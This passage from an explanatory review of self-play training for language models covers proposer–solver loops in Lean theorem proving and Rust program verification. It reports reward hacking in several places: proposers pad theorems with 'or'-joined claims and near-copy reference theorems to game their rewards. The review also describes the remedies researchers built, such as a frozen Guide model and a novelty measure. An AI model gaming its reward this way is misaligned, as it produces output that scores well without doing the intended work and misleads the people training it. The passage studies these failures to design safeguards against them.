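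Either safeguard was therefore enough to prevent collapse in the simple language, but in Python only the gate prevented it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the truth-based reward fails, which is a stronger claim than the results support. A run can also avoid collapse without learning. The gated runs scored 0.60 to 0.63, but with 150 test expressions the sampling error on each score is about 0.04, so even their advantage over the better ungated run is uncertain.

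### Valid theorems that teach little

Formal mathematics offers a stricter check than running a program twice. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step, so a solver cannot earn a reward for a false theorem. But a theorem can be true and pointless, such as "If n is both even and odd, then n = 7", which has a valid proof because its premises contradict each other.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such theorems over a very long run. They gave a 7-billion-parameter solver 3,323 Lean problems and measured how many it could eventually solve. For each unsolved problem, a proposer (the "Conjecturer") writes a simpler related theorem for the solver to practise on. The solver makes eight attempts at every problem. The proposer earns 1 − s, as in *Absolute Zero*, except that the easiest 30% of its theorems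 earn nothing.

With this reward alone, the proposer learned to write long conclusions made of several claims joined by "or". To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one of the claims, but it first has to find one it can prove. Extra claims can therefore lower its success rate without making the mathematics deeper. The share of theorems with such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in those problems. The solver got far more theorems it could learn from, yet it solved fewer of the original problems than when it trained on better theorems.

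Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, the Guide. It is a frozen copy of the starting model that reads each new theorem next to its target problem and rates its relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (1) or not (0). If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise,

Guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

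and the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by 1 − s. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A string of unrelated claims joined by "or" earns nothing, however hard it is.

With the Guide, the theorems stayed about as short and simple as the original problems. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the small prover had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. That comparison favours the small model because it had practised on these problems hundreds of times. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison, and the researchers estimate that self-play with the Guide would eventually solve 7% more.

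They also removed parts of the method, which shows how much each contributes. In descending order of problems solved, the versions were:

1. The full method.
2. The same method without the Guide.
3. A frozen proposer, which still sees the target problem.
4. A trained proposer with neither the Guide nor a target problem, which did no better than reinforcement learning without any new theorems.

The Guide raises the estimated final solve rate modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%. This gain is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which the researchers treat differences with caution, but the full method was ahead at every stage of training. Showing the proposer a target problem mattered more. Without one, it wrote many difficult theorems that did not help with the problems the researchers wanted to solve.

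The frozen proposer came third, behind a proposer that drifted into clumsy theorems. The frozen proposer could not drift, but as the solver improved, fewer and fewer of its theorems were hard enough to be worth training on.

The Guide is an anchor that people did much to shape. Bailey and colleagues ran a long test, read the theorems, identified faults and wrote instructions against them, including one about conclusions joined by "or". The Guide therefore works against the faults they saw, but a proposer could still find new ones, and the researchers expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns.

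### When the solver becomes too predictable

Bailey and colleagues also found that the solver can stop the proposer from learning. They replaced the solver's training method with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and it began to attempt each theorem nearly the same way every time.

Suppose the solver has a 30% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. The chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the proposer usually gets some reward for writing the theorem. If the solver instead makes the same attempt eight times, all eight succeed or all eight fail, and the proposer gets no reward either way. A slightly too hard theorem then gets the same reward as an absurd one. With CISPO, most success rates were 0 or 1, the proposer did not learn, and the final result was essentially the same as with no proposer.

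The researchers avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time, and entropy stayed stable. They suggest that new theorems from the proposer help keep it stable, so that each role supports the other. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty might do the same, so the penalty could be useful in self-play for more than preserving the proposer's style. The monitoring in Chae and colleagues' study also makes more sense, since a solver that loses its randomness first threatens the proposer's reward.

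### Measuring what a problem is worth

The Guide judges usefulness by reading a theorem. *CompassPlay* instead estimates how training on a problem would change the solver. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new problem with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient on reference problems that represent the desired skill. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the loss on the reference problems by approximately

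η × (g · g_ref)

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the solver's gradient on the new problem and its gradient on the reference problems, so it is highest when both would move the solver in the same direction. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, solvers trained with this reward scored 1.5 points higher on coding benchmarks and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than solvers trained with *Absolute Zero*'s reward.

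The proposer never saw those 32 problems. In a Lean version of the experiment, the reference was the proof of a theorem that appeared in the proposer's prompt, and the easiest way to match its gradient was to copy the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a reward for difficulty, that share fell below 1% by round 40. Multiplying the gradient-matching reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. Training with this modified reward solved as many theorems as training with the difficulty reward and used 40% less compute, though each method was run only once.

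Relevance to a target can therefore conflict with variety. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that difficulty and quantity do not guarantee variety either. They model theorems as points in a graph and link two if every possible prover would find them about equally hard. If the graph is well enough connected, and training generalises as they assume, a proposer that moves at random between linked theorems makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially, but these could all be of one kind, such as longer and longer arithmetic sums.

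Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's six are all in the same cluster, that prover has fewer new theorems within reach. Chen and Li suggest using a proposer that increases the number within reach. They cite problems in two earlier systems as motivation. In one, the proposer produced longer conjectures instead of deeper ones, and in the other, the developers had to filter out artificially complicated theorems. Chen and Li have not yet shown that their proposer would prevent either problem in practice.

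### A proposer that learns only from its prompt

A trained proposer can find ways to exploit its reward, and one response is to give the proposer no reward. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do for every allowed input. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the tool Verus checks the proof. Ordinary tests cover only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass them.

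The proposer's parameters never change. The researchers prompt it with 12 earlier specifications, each labeled from "easy" to "impossible" according to the current solver's success rate, and request a new one at a given difficulty. As the solver improves, the examples and labels change. In each round, the researchers retrain the original solver on verified solutions to all the specifications collected so far, so old material stays in the data.

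The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on three sets of specifications, the first of which also supplied the starting examples.

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No checking of solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

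Checking solutions mattered most, and removing that check cut every score by more than half. On two of the three sets, refreshing the examples mattered more than the difficulty labels. With fixed examples, 29% of the new specifications were unique, compared with 45% when the examples were refreshed. The labels gave the proposer weak control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded 55% of the time on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

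Spreading 1,000 new specifications over five rounds instead of one also helped, raising the result on the first set from 21.0% to 42.3%. A changing prompt thus gives a frozen proposer some of the adaptability that Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer lacked.

The experiment does not show that this proposer avoids useless problems. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only a sorted list, and Verus would confirm the proof. Wilf and colleagues filter out malformed specifications, but nothing in their method measures whether a specification is worth meeting. Their main experiment also took only about a day on one machine. In Bailey and colleagues' run without a Guide, the degenerate theorems became dominant only at around 4 million generated outputs, so a shorter experiment could easily miss such a change.

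### The learnable-information argument

Liu and colleagues offer a general explanation of why self-play stalls. They argue that the loop keeps producing data, but the data contain no more for the model to learn. Their definition starts from all the models P that fit within a fixed limit on size and computing time, and picks the one that minimises

|P| + average of log [1 / P(X)]

where X is the data and |P| is the length of the model's description. The second term measures how badly the model predicts the data. The learnable information is |P| for the best model, and the second term is whatever still looks random to a learner with those limits.

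A text that repeats "ab" forever contains almost no learnable information, because a tiny model predicts it perfectly. Random digits also contain almost none, because no model can predict them. A collection of lists paired with their sorted versions contains more, because a model can learn the sorting rule. The amount depends on the learner, so a larger model can find order in a problem set that looks random to a small one.

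This also explains how a model can learn from problems it wrote itself. A proposer can multiply 61 by 53 and ask for the prime factors of 3,233. It already has the answer, while the solver has to do the harder work of factoring. Liu and colleagues recommend that designers maintain such gaps by improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, let the model's size or reasoning time grow, and have the loop search for new material from outside.

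Their evidence is preliminary. They estimated learnable information by measuring how much a model's loss on each piece of data fell from its first use in training to the end. In a self-play run on *Absolute Zero*'s tasks, the estimate fluctuated widely instead of rising. This is consistent with their argument, but they did not test whether deliberately increasing learnable information makes progress last longer.

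More learnable information would not guarantee better problems, either. In Bailey and colleagues' study, the solver could learn to prove long theorems made of statements joined by "or", and the unguided proposer supplied more theorems to learn from than the guided one, but its theorems helped the solver less with the target problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some learnable information may be irrelevant to the task, and recommend measuring task accuracy as well.

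All of these methods rely on a success rate that a program or proof checker can confirm. In their paper on self-play with scarce data, Yu and colleagues note that subjects without such a checker have no clear measure of difficulty. In those subjects, a proposer may alternate between trivial and impossible requests, and they expect it to favour tidy, familiar tasks over rarer, more demanding ones, such as interpreting a subtle metaphor.
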